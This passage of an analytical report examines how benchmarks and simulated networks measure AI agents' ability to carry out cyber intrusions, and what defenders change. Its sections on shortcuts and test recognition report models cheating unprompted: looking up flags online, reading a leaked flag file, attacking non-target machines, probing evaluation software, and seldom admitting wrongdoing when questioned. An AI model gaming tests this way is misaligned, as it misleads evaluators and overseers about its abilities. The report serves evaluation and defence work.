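However, memory doesn't explain the whole rise in scores. Irregular's experts wrote a private set of tasks designed to avoid overlap with public ones. On the hardest of these, which require skills such as chaining several flaws and reverse-engineering undocumented protocols, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Better scaffolds, training data and reasoning all contributed to the rise, but the models had no published solutions to recall.

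### Solutions found during the run

A model that has never seen a task can still look up the answer if the testers give it internet access. AISI deliberately allows internet access in some tests because a capable human attacker would have it too.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect by adding a web search tool to D-CIPHER, which raised its solve rate on the old tasks from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 cases of what they call cheating in the logs. The agent looked for the flag in 63 cases and for a write-up in the other eight. In one case, it installed the software package that distributes the benchmark and read the answer there. Part of the improvement may still be legitimate, since human players also search for techniques.

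CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found far fewer cases when it searched the logs of its past evaluations in late 2025. It used a tool based on a language model, and staff checked the successful cases by hand. On Cybench, they confirmed that GPT-5 had found three solutions online and OpenAI's older o3 had found one. They confirmed none for nine other models, though the tool may have missed some cases. The instructions probably explain much of the difference from Lee's result, because Lee's agent began every task with a web search.

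Blocking the internet altogether would create the opposite error, understating the agent's ability. An attacker can look up known flaws in the software a foreign target runs, and an agent that does this well is more dangerous than one that can't. But the attacker can't look up the solution for that particular network, so a fair test would allow general research and block the write-ups, as Kassianik and colleagues tried to do with keyword filters on their defensive questions.

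### Shortcuts through the test environment

Agents find mistakes in test environments. CAISI discovered that it had left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read, and that some had read it. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular published flaw and prove it by causing some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. CAISI found that several models caused the effect without using the flaw on its private version of the benchmark, often on the same few tasks.

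These two shortcuts have different implications for foreign targets. A flag in a configuration file exists only because someone built a test, so finding it predicts nothing about foreign targets, but taking a server offline by an unintended route might work equally well on somebody else's server. CAISI counts both as cheating, regardless of what the model understood about the rules, because the test no longer measures what the evaluator intended. This is sensible for a benchmark, but someone predicting attacks would want to know which kind of shortcut the model took.

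In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried, unprompted, to cheat in its CTF-style tests. The models searched for solutions online, attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with an attempt as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats such figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more.

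Most of this cheating doesn't end up in the scores. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks. But people have to do the checking, and asking the model is a poor substitute. When AISI questioned models about their attempts, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

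### Familiar code and unfamiliar machines

An agent may also do well on a task it has never seen because the software resembles software it has seen. Honarvar and colleagues measured this effect by rewriting 16 CTFs in Python, turning each into a family of 24 versions with the same flaw and the same basic solution. They chose tasks that good models could already solve, so that a failure would be due to the changes, and gave every version to each of 13 model configurations five times.

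| Version of the task | Share of attempts solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All names in the code replaced | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with names replaced | 55.7% |
| Heavy disguise by a separate obfuscation program | 28.4% |

Replacing the names made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on recognisable labels. They could still have used a remembered method, because the flaw stayed the same. Clutter hurt performance much more and roughly doubled total tool calls, from 4,440 to 8,776. Almost 98% of failures happened because the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, so some of those attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

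Old in-house software at a foreign organisation may be cluttered in somewhat similar ways, and commercial software is sometimes deliberately obfuscated. The experiment suggests that an agent could still succeed against such code but would need more time and commands. It doesn't cover unfamiliar programming languages or hardware.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues provide a little evidence on hardware. Their own model, alias1, solved 67% of the basic CTFs, 31% of the Cybench tasks and 22% (6 out of 27) of a set about industrial and mobile robots. The six it solved mostly involved simpler flaws, such as default passwords. The robot tasks may have been harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, and the 22% comes from one model in October 2025, so it doesn't show what the best agents can do now. The lower score is still a reason not to predict success on operational technology (OT) from puzzles on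 ordinary Linux machines.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested than when it treats the target as a real organisation. It might try harder, take more risks, or comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. An agent in a CTF will almost inevitably detect the test, because its instructions are to find a flag.

CAISI looked for attempts to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the task, without solving it. All 14 models tried this on at least one task, and some did it in a majority of their attempts, but the guesses never worked. Guessing makes sense only in a competition, where someone has hidden a flag with a recognisable format, so at least some of the time these models were using a tactic that nobody would try against a foreign network.

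The guessing shows that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but not how much it changes scores. To measure the effect on scores, testers would have to run the same task with and without the signs of a test. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough. AISI found cases where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it, but in many others the model wrote nothing about the action. If a model doesn't mention the test, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed it.

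### RAND's study of novices and agents

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, originally used CTFs to study people. It gave novices and more technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity, up to eight hours to work on a set of challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

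Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They used plain prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened only to deal with hung processes. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what even fairly technical people with a chatbot could not do in 2025, and that novices will probably be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

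The title slightly overstates the evidence, because the researchers ran the agent themselves and no novices took part in the second experiment. Their prompts were simple enough that a novice could plausibly have written them, and it is hard to see what other expertise the task required. The second experiment also changed both the model and the setup, replacing a chatbot with an agent that runs its own commands. This hardly matters for judging what attackers can do today, but it means the earlier result partly reflected people's difficulty in carrying out a chatbot's advice. Testers who had read that result as a limit on the models would have been wrong within a year.

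The extension to unpatched systems is reasonable for a single exposed machine with a known flaw, but much less so for a whole organisation, where the novice would also have to pick a target, find the weak machine and avoid being caught.

During the retest, one model came across traces that a different model had left on a target and used them to finish faster and more cheaply. Testers can prevent this contamination by resetting the machines, but on a foreign network, such traces could help an attacker if the owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion.

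Sperisen and colleagues think that CTFs may be close to saturation and that ranges of passive, vulnerable machines will soon follow. They call for tests with active defenders, partly because defenders also have AI and attack-only tests don't measure how much it helps them. They acknowledge that such tests are more complex and expensive, and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

### Whether failure is still informative

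CTFs became popular partly because they are cheap. The 117 attempts that Kassianik and colleagues made with GPT-5.5 cost $42.47 in total. Testers can also repeat a CTF exactly, which is almost impossible on a live network. And because CTFs test skills separately, they can show a developer that an agent fails at cryptography but succeeds at web security. It is much harder to diagnose why a realistic intrusion failed halfway.

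When the best models solved 10% of Cybench, their failures were also useful evidence about the risk of misuse. A model that couldn't solve one bounded puzzle, with a guaranteed solution and no defenders watching, was unlikely to carry out a long operation against a hardened target. It might still have succeeded against a weaker one. Cybench tasks come from professional-level competitions, and many real organisations have weaknesses, such as an unchanged default password, that are easier to exploit than anything in such a competition.

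When a model scores near the maximum, its failures often have causes other than a lack of skill. GPT-5.5's 94.1% amounts to about 110 successes in 117 attempts, and Kassianik and colleagues counted seven refusals among its failures, so it seems to have solved every task it agreed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, or 11 successes, because it refused the other 106 attempts. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. Other conditions may have changed between the two runs, but the 9.4% greatly understated Sol's ability.

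Failure is still somewhat informative about weaker models. In the same study, GLM 4.7 Flash solved 25.6% of Cybench under the $2.10 limit, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. Testers can also make the tasks harder, as Honarvar and colleagues did, or write new ones in private. For the strongest models, the old sets are now mainly useful for checking that the scaffold works. Claude Mythos Preview had a perfect score on Cybench but failed to complete a simulated OT network in outside tests that Anthropic reported in the same document.

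## Results on simulated networks built by the testers

On a cyber range, an agent must do much that a CTF doesn't require, such as working out which machines matter, using what it learns on one machine to attack the next, and recovering from dead ends. Success on a range is therefore better evidence than success on a CTF that an agent could carry out a real intrusion, though how much better depends on what the builders included. AISI has built several ranges of increasing difficulty, and people who argue that AI can break into companies cite its results most often.

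### How AISI builds a range

The builders of a range decide which machines it contains, how they connect, where the attacker starts and what counts as success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's usual method, in which experts arrange machines, services and flaws into a chain so that each step of the attack makes the next one possible. The agent starts where an attacker would first get access to the network.

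A chain of steps makes partial progress easy to score, but an agent that gets stuck at one step never tries the later ones, even those it would have found easy. AISI adds that testers can't tell from a stall alone whether the agent lacks the hacking skill for that step or can't keep a long plan going. The difference matters for foreign targets because a missing skill is a handicap only on targets that require it, while an agent that loses track of its plan will probably do so on any large network.

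In the summer of 2026, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. Leaving out defenders makes runs more comparable, because people respond differently each time, but it also makes a range easier to attack than the same network would be under a competent owner.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company, has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The planted attack path has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

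Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The three full runs account for 96 of Mythos's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, only about two more than Opus's average.

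Results improved within a few weeks or months. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3, though the AI news site gentic.news puts GPT-5.5 at 2. The discrepancy hardly matters, because ten runs are too few to tell such similar models apart. Even the rise from three successes to six could be luck, since two models that each had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

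Over 32 steps, even a real doubling of the completion rate could come from a small gain in skill. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate per step from about 96% to 98% would raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

AISI cautiously concluded from the first Mythos result that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had gained access to the network. It warned that its test ranges may be easier than real environments. Even this conclusion goes slightly beyond the test, because the weaknesses in a real company may not form a complete attack route. It seems a safe claim about some small companies, but a poor basis for predicting success against any particular one.

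### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is a range that simulates an industrial control system, a form of OT. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but this is almost no evidence about whether AI agents can attack OT, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section before it could try the industrial part.

The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. At least three runs therefore got through the industrial section, but the model's success rate there is unclear without knowing where the other seven stopped. It could be anywhere from 30%, if all ten runs reached the section, to 100%, if only three did.

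The success was also limited to the equipment that AISI simulated. A foreign plant may run different devices, and in known cases of industrial sabotage the attackers prepared for one particular plant. The result suggests that OT is not in itself a barrier to these models, though unfamiliar OT might still stop them.

### Zero Energy

AISI wanted a range that would stay difficult for longer, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted attack path. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped to review its security architecture.

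Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives details from AISI's technical report. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling accounts and permissions on Windows machines. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run protective software. The agent started on its own machine, connected to the network but without any network accounts. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and prove this by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective.

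AISI tested three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

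An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines featured these figures, but that run was about three times faster than the median. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to some coverage comparing the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network. Building a network is a different job from breaking into it, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would fare against human attackers.

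Twelve successes put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this one network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Higher token use doesn't seem to explain the result, since the median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones. Sol's failure is weaker evidence, because AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

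The success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two months later. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. An estimate of the risk to a well-configured network based on Sol's result would have been out of date by September.

How the models succeeded may matter more for foreign targets than how often they did. AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. An agent that only applies known techniques needs a target with a known weakness, so one that can investigate an unfamiliar system has a better chance on a network that nobody designed as a test.

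### Which way Zero Energy's limits bias the result

The most important omission is probably a security team. Software on the machines blocked some activity automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts and responded to them. The result therefore overstates the chance of success against organisations with such a team, by an amount this test can't measure. AISI says the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive team many chances to notice an intruder. The omission matters much less for organisations where nobody is watching the network, as in many small ones.

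A mistake in the range also made the models' task easier. AISI had meant them to break into outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services from their starting position. They still had no login details and had to defeat those services, but AISI concedes that they effectively started from assumed compromise. The result is evidence about what happens after an attacker gets in, and it overstates the chance of success for one who still has to get in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of the range. The mistake shouldn't give defenders much comfort, though, because a serious configuration error got through even after experts had reviewed the network's design.

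AISI had to switch off a set of Windows security features, including one that isolates stored credentials, because they worked badly on simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both choices make the result too optimistic for a fully updated network with those features switched on, though many real networks have neither the features nor the updates. The narrow goal also makes the result too optimistic, because a spy who gains control of a research network still has to find the right files and get them out unnoticed.

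Lack of internet access, by contrast, biases the result downward. Looking up recently published flaws would have been especially useful against machines missing updates, and nobody had published a solution to Zero Energy that could have inflated the score. The models would probably have done at least as well with a connection. They might also have done better with an improved scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

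The network's small size could bias the result either way. A larger network offers more ways in and more forgotten machines, but it also gives the agent more to search and more chances to get lost. Since the Astra models coped with runs of 15 to 40 hours, getting lost may be less of a problem for them than it was for the models of 2025. That would make a large network easier for them overall, but AISI hasn't tested this.

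The effect of leaving out cloud systems is harder to assess. Most organisations now rely on cloud providers to manage identities and security, and AISI calls a fully on-premises network unusual. The test provides no evidence about cloud services, which could be better or worse protected than the systems the models faced. Real users would probably help the attacker, because people reuse passwords, store files in the wrong places and fall for deception, though some might report something odd. Old software would add weaknesses, although the experiment by Honarvar and colleagues suggests that cluttered code would slow an agent down.

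Because the safeguards were disabled, the result overstates what ordinary customers could do. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The result is the right one to use for a state that develops its own models or a thief with a copy of Astra, and it may become the right one for everyone else. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests, but it cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

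### How AISI and the NCSC read the results

AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, so nobody knows how difficult a network it could handle. But like OpenAI's lower bounds, this floor applies to performance on the test, not to success against foreign targets.

AISI also says that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, and in particular that they meet the second condition in OpenAI's definition, a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target. OpenAI's browser and kernel tests had left that condition open. AISI's evidence is strong in that the models were given only a goal and did original research to reach it. It is weaker on "end to end", because the router error removed much of the work of getting in. Zero Energy also may not count as hardened by every definition, because it had no one to respond to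 an attack. It was still much better protected than The Last Ones, though AISI can't say by how much.

The NCSC had already encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences, but its response in December was more urgent. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin reports that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

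The NCSC's advice to "all organisations" covers far more than one small on-premises network, but it is easier to justify than a prediction of success. An organisation that strengthens its defences unnecessarily wastes some money, while one that relies too much on the test's limits for reassurance may lose much more. The NCSC is also concerned with the whole country, and an agent that failed against most British organisations could still break into a great many. However, the agency helped to review the range and was responding at least partly to AISI's findings, so its warning doesn't independently confirm that the result transfers.

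### AgentCyberRange

AISI doesn't publish The Last Ones, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether another network would produce the same result. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an open alternative with eight ranges, built with help from six experienced security specialists. Its two parts test breaking in and moving around inside separately.

In the first part, an agent looks for flaws in 15 real web applications, including WordPress. The applications contain 110 flaws that count towards the score: 18 zero-days, 56 that are already public and 36 artificial ones that the researchers added. In the second part, the agent has a way into a network like a company's and tries to take over as much of it as possible. The eight networks contain 156 machines, but 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some networks also have antivirus software,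 honeypots (bait machines that reveal an intruder) or a simulated defender.

Liu and colleagues tested six models, each in a coding scaffold, and gave them three attempts. The agents started with only an address. The second part gives credit for each machine taken over, so its scores aren't comparable with AISI's counts of completed runs.

| Model | Web flaws exploited, average | Internal machines taken over, average |
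|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

When the researchers told GPT-5.5 the location and type of the web flaws, its score rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. When they gave it a map of the internal network and details of the network's weaknesses, its score on that network rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. The lower figures are the better starting point for estimating success against foreign targets.

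Agents often failed because they didn't find the part of the system where the flaw was. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the web flaws that were two interactions from the front page, but only 11% of those six away. Inside the networks, agents wasted effort on machines with no useful weakness. In one case, they took over a company wiki but didn't properly search it for the passwords that would have got them further. They also repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that these systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

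Several features of the test may have made the agents look weaker than they were. Each task had a two-hour limit, and GPT-5.5 spent an average of 85 minutes on each network. All of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy would have counted as failures under such a limit. In the web part, the grader also gave no credit for flaws outside the researchers' list. Some agents found real flaws there that an attacker could have used, including a zero-day in the image-generation program ComfyUI. The 36 artificial flaws and the planted attack paths bias the results in the agents' favor.

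The comparison between models also has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used four scaffolds, so a higher score may partly reflect a better scaffold. They also left out 12 trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. If Opus refused some kinds of network more often than others, its score doesn't represent its performance on the full set. Because the test is now public, developers may train later models on it, deliberately or not.

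It is most useful for predicting transfer because it has eight networks. In some, the best agents took over nearly every machine that counted, and in others they got no further than the entry point. An evaluator who had built only one of the eight might have concluded that GPT-5.5 could take over a company's network, or that it couldn't get past the entry point. Zero Energy is a single network, so AISI's 12 runs on it can't rule out the same kind of variation between networks for GPT-6.2 Astra.

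### Whether models rank alike across ranges

Liu and colleagues' six systems rank in the same order by average score in both parts of the test, except that DeepSeek and GLM tie on web applications. The two parts require fairly different skills, so this is an encouraging sign that a ranking may carry over to a new setting. But the order is clear only after several attempts. On the first attempt, Opus 4.7 came second on web applications and tied for fourth on internal networks. With only one run per model, the ranking would have seemed to depend on the environment, though much of the change was probably due to chance.

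In AISI's tests of open-weight models, two models did relatively worse on a simulated network than on short tasks, and chance is less likely to explain this gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. GLM 5.2 performed at the level of Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only at that of Opus 4.5 on the range. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, though it treats them as weaker evidence because there are few of them. Short tasks seem to overstate the ability of some models that can't sustain a long attack, and those models would probably do worse than expected on a foreign network as well.

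The gap between two models can change from one test to another even when their order stays the same. In Irregular's short network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On the Zero Energy range, Astra solved every completed run and Sol solved none. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on that range, so nobody knows how the best models from Anthropic or Google would rank. AISI expects to test other developers' models in future.

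## Experiments that add defences to the same test

Zero Energy, like AISI's earlier ranges, had no security team to respond to an intrusion. When Claude Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, AISI wrote that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, partly because the range had no such team. The most direct way to find out is to run the same agent on the same network with and without a defence. If nothing else changes, the difference between the results estimates how far the undefended test overstates success against a defended network. The defended run also provides a success rate for the reweighting formula that evaluators would otherwise have to guess.

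The estimate is good only if nothing but the defence changes. It also requires repeated runs, because an agent can do much better on one attempt than on the next. Most experiments published in 2025 and 2026 fall short on at least one of these requirements.

### An AI agent as defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had one AI agent defend a network while another attacked it. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organisation's own machines. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agents' scaffold, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the test networks. Their companies sell such agents and ranges, so these researchers have a commercial interest in finding that AI defends networks well and that ranges need a defender.

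They started with two networks from MHBench, an open-source range platform, and ended each session after 60 minutes.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| An agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

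The two defender models did almost equally well. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 100% to 0% on both networks, but on the larger one the attacker had captured only 67% of the flags to begin with. The paper gives one result for each arrangement, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the defence varies from run to run and that single runs are not enough to assess it.

The zeros are probably not due to luck, since they appear on both networks with both defender models. A more serious problem is that the defenders of the larger network made every server unreachable. This stops an attacker, but it would also stop the business that owns the servers from using them, and the scoring ignored that. The defenders also had administrative control from the start and locked the machines down before the attacker could establish itself. The result is therefore mostly about rapid hardening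 and provides little evidence about catching an intruder who is already inside.

The two networks from CYBER RANGES were more elaborate, and the sessions had no fixed time limit. The defender got a 30-minute head start, the administrators' passwords and a full description of the network. On the first network, which simulates a technology company, the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered in 4 hours 11 minutes when there was no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes, which the paper reports as a 45% reduction in machines taken over.

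However, the 11 comes from the attacker's better of two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker took only 6 machines after some workstations crashed, so compared with that session, the defender made no difference to the count. The delay is better evidence that the defender had an effect, though it too rests on one defended session. When alias2-mini was the defender, the attacker again took 11 machines, in 4 hours 45 minutes, and the defender accidentally locked itself out.

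The second network simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over both. It took no machines in nearly 7 hours against Opus 4.6, which detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. But it also took none in 4 hours 39 minutes against alias2-mini, which had mostly guarded the wrong parts of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure against alias2-mini to protections the network already had, such as strong passwords. The network had the same protections in the undefended sessions, and the attacker took only three machines in the first of those, which lasted about four hours. Some of the defender's apparent effect therefore probably comes from the attacker having less time.

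The size of the drop also depends on what counts as success. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study with a similar design, counts a network as compromised if the attacker gains control of its central system of accounts or spreads to at least three machines. The attacker gained control of the technology company's accounts both with and without a defender, so this rule shows no reduction between two sessions that show a 45% reduction by another measure.

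### Built-in security controls

Many organisations have no one watching their network but do have software that blocks certain actions. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how such controls affect one stage of an attack, keeping access to a machine after its owner restarts it or cancels the stolen login. The agent started with limited access to the machine. The researchers ran five models on 128 tasks with the controls off and then on, using the same scaffold. They allowed three attempts of up to 40 turns each and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

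| Model | Solved, controls off | Solved, controls on | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 17 | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 14 | 27% |
| GLM 5.2 | 44 | 13 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 11 | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 | 7 | 29% |

This is the cleanest comparison of the group, since the tasks, models and budgets stay the same. Success rates fell by between 13 percentage points (Kimi) and 30 (DeepSeek), but every model kept between a quarter and a third of its successes. The models also stayed in the same order, except that the controls broke a tie at the top. This is further evidence that rankings carry over better than success rates, at least when all the models use the same scaffold.

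The steadiness may be partly due to chance. With only 17 successes, Sol's true share could easily be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Of the 128 tasks, 73 use the same type of control, which blocks software or settings that lack a valid signature, and a different mix of controls might give a different share. The controls also don't adapt to what the attacker does, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of the benchmark.

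*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added a different kind of defence, a firewall that filters requests to a website. Seven models from 2025 each had five attempts at every task, and none solved any of the three tasks with a firewall. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 7 of 17 tasks involving a single unprotected flaw.

The paper reports no results for the three protected websites with the firewall removed, which weakens that comparison. If Claude had a 41% chance of succeeding on each of them (its rate on the 17 unprotected tasks), it would have failed all three about 20% of the time without any firewall. The flaws behind the firewalls were simple, so the firewalls probably mattered, but the experiment can't show how much.

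PACEbench also tested flaws both in isolation and within groups of machines. Claude's score fell from 0.41 on isolated flaws to 0.26 on the groups, some of which included fully patched machines. Several models could exploit one flaw in isolation, but none managed it when the machine was one of three. PACEbench attributes this to harmless machines, although its task list shows that all three were vulnerable. Either way, having to choose where to look lowered the success rate, so a test that points the agent at one machine will overstate its success on a network, even one without defences.

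### Detection at three levels

*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) varied how well the defender could detect an attack, across three levels. The attacker started inside a small Windows network and had to complete one of five missions, such as stealing login details or moving to a second machine. At the lowest level, the defending agent had no detection rules and had to read logs cluttered with ordinary activity. At the middle level, it had clean logs and four detection rules. At the highest, it also had information about the attacker's known methods.

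Zheng and Zhu compared their own agent, also called ZERO-APT, with three others. All four used Claude Opus 4.7, so the differences come from the scaffolds. They ran each agent 20 times on each mission at each level, so each figure is based on 100 runs.

| Agent | Weak detection | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| Aurora | 84% | 20% | 0% |
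| PentestGPT | 70% | 41% | 12% |

With this many runs, chance can't explain the overall decline. The table also shows a ranking that fails to transfer, since Aurora beat PentestGPT against weak detection but lost to it at both higher levels. Aurora plans its whole attack beforehand and can't change the plan, which seldom mattered when the defender noticed almost nothing. Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds can change the ranking of models on ordinary tasks, and here the scaffold determines how well the same model performs once the defender notices it.

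The percentages are harder to interpret than the trend. Even the lowest level includes a defender, so the study has no undefended result to compare with. Moving from weak to medium detection changes both the logs and the rules, which makes it impossible to separate their effects. The defender only detects, and a third agent, the judge, decides whether its evidence is convincing. If it is, the attacker gets no credit for that round and can't repeat the actions involved. In a real intrusion, the owner might respond to a convincing detection by disconnecting the machine and ending the attack, or might not read the alert at all.

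ZERO-APT also receives the judge's explanations of its rulings, including what the defender detected. Claude Code is told only whether it succeeded, and Aurora gets no feedback. An intruder in a foreign network doesn't receive a report on how it was caught, so the 52% is probably too high for an attacker without that help. The extra information may also explain part of the gap between ZERO-APT and Claude Code, which Zheng and Zhu attribute to ZERO-APT's better design.

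### What defending costs the owner

None of the scores in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* penalised a defender for cutting off its own users. Another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI* by the makers of the CAI agent, from October 2025, suggests that this omission matters. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues held 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's identical one. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and the competition platform checked whether each machine's services kept working.

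Attackers on 13 of the 46 teams (28.3%) broke in, while defenders on 25 teams (54.3%) fixed at least one flaw, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But only 11 teams (23.9%) fixed a flaw while keeping their services fully available, and only 7 (15.2%) did both without the opponent breaking in. Neither of these lower figures differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, so defenders had no significant advantage once their services had to stay fully available.

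This doesn't establish that attack and defence are equally easy. Under the strictest definition, the attackers lead by 13 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point deficit to a 30-point lead. That definition also disadvantages defenders, because it counts a team that fixed nothing as a failure even if nobody broke in. Since every machine had a defender, the study can't measure how many break-ins the defenders prevented. Its most useful result for judging the other experiments is that 14 of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw failed to keep their services fully available, sometimes because the agent had altered settings unrelated to the flaw.

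*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports the same trade-off among automated defenders that are not language models. Over 134 simulated attacks, the defender that limited the damage most also caused the most disruption through its own countermeasures. A variant that disabled fewer machines did best overall. The owner of a hospital or bank that has to keep running would presumably choose something like this variant and accept a somewhat higher risk of intrusion. The zeros in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* therefore probably underestimate attackers' success against organisations that must stay open.

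### Simulated defenders and real security teams

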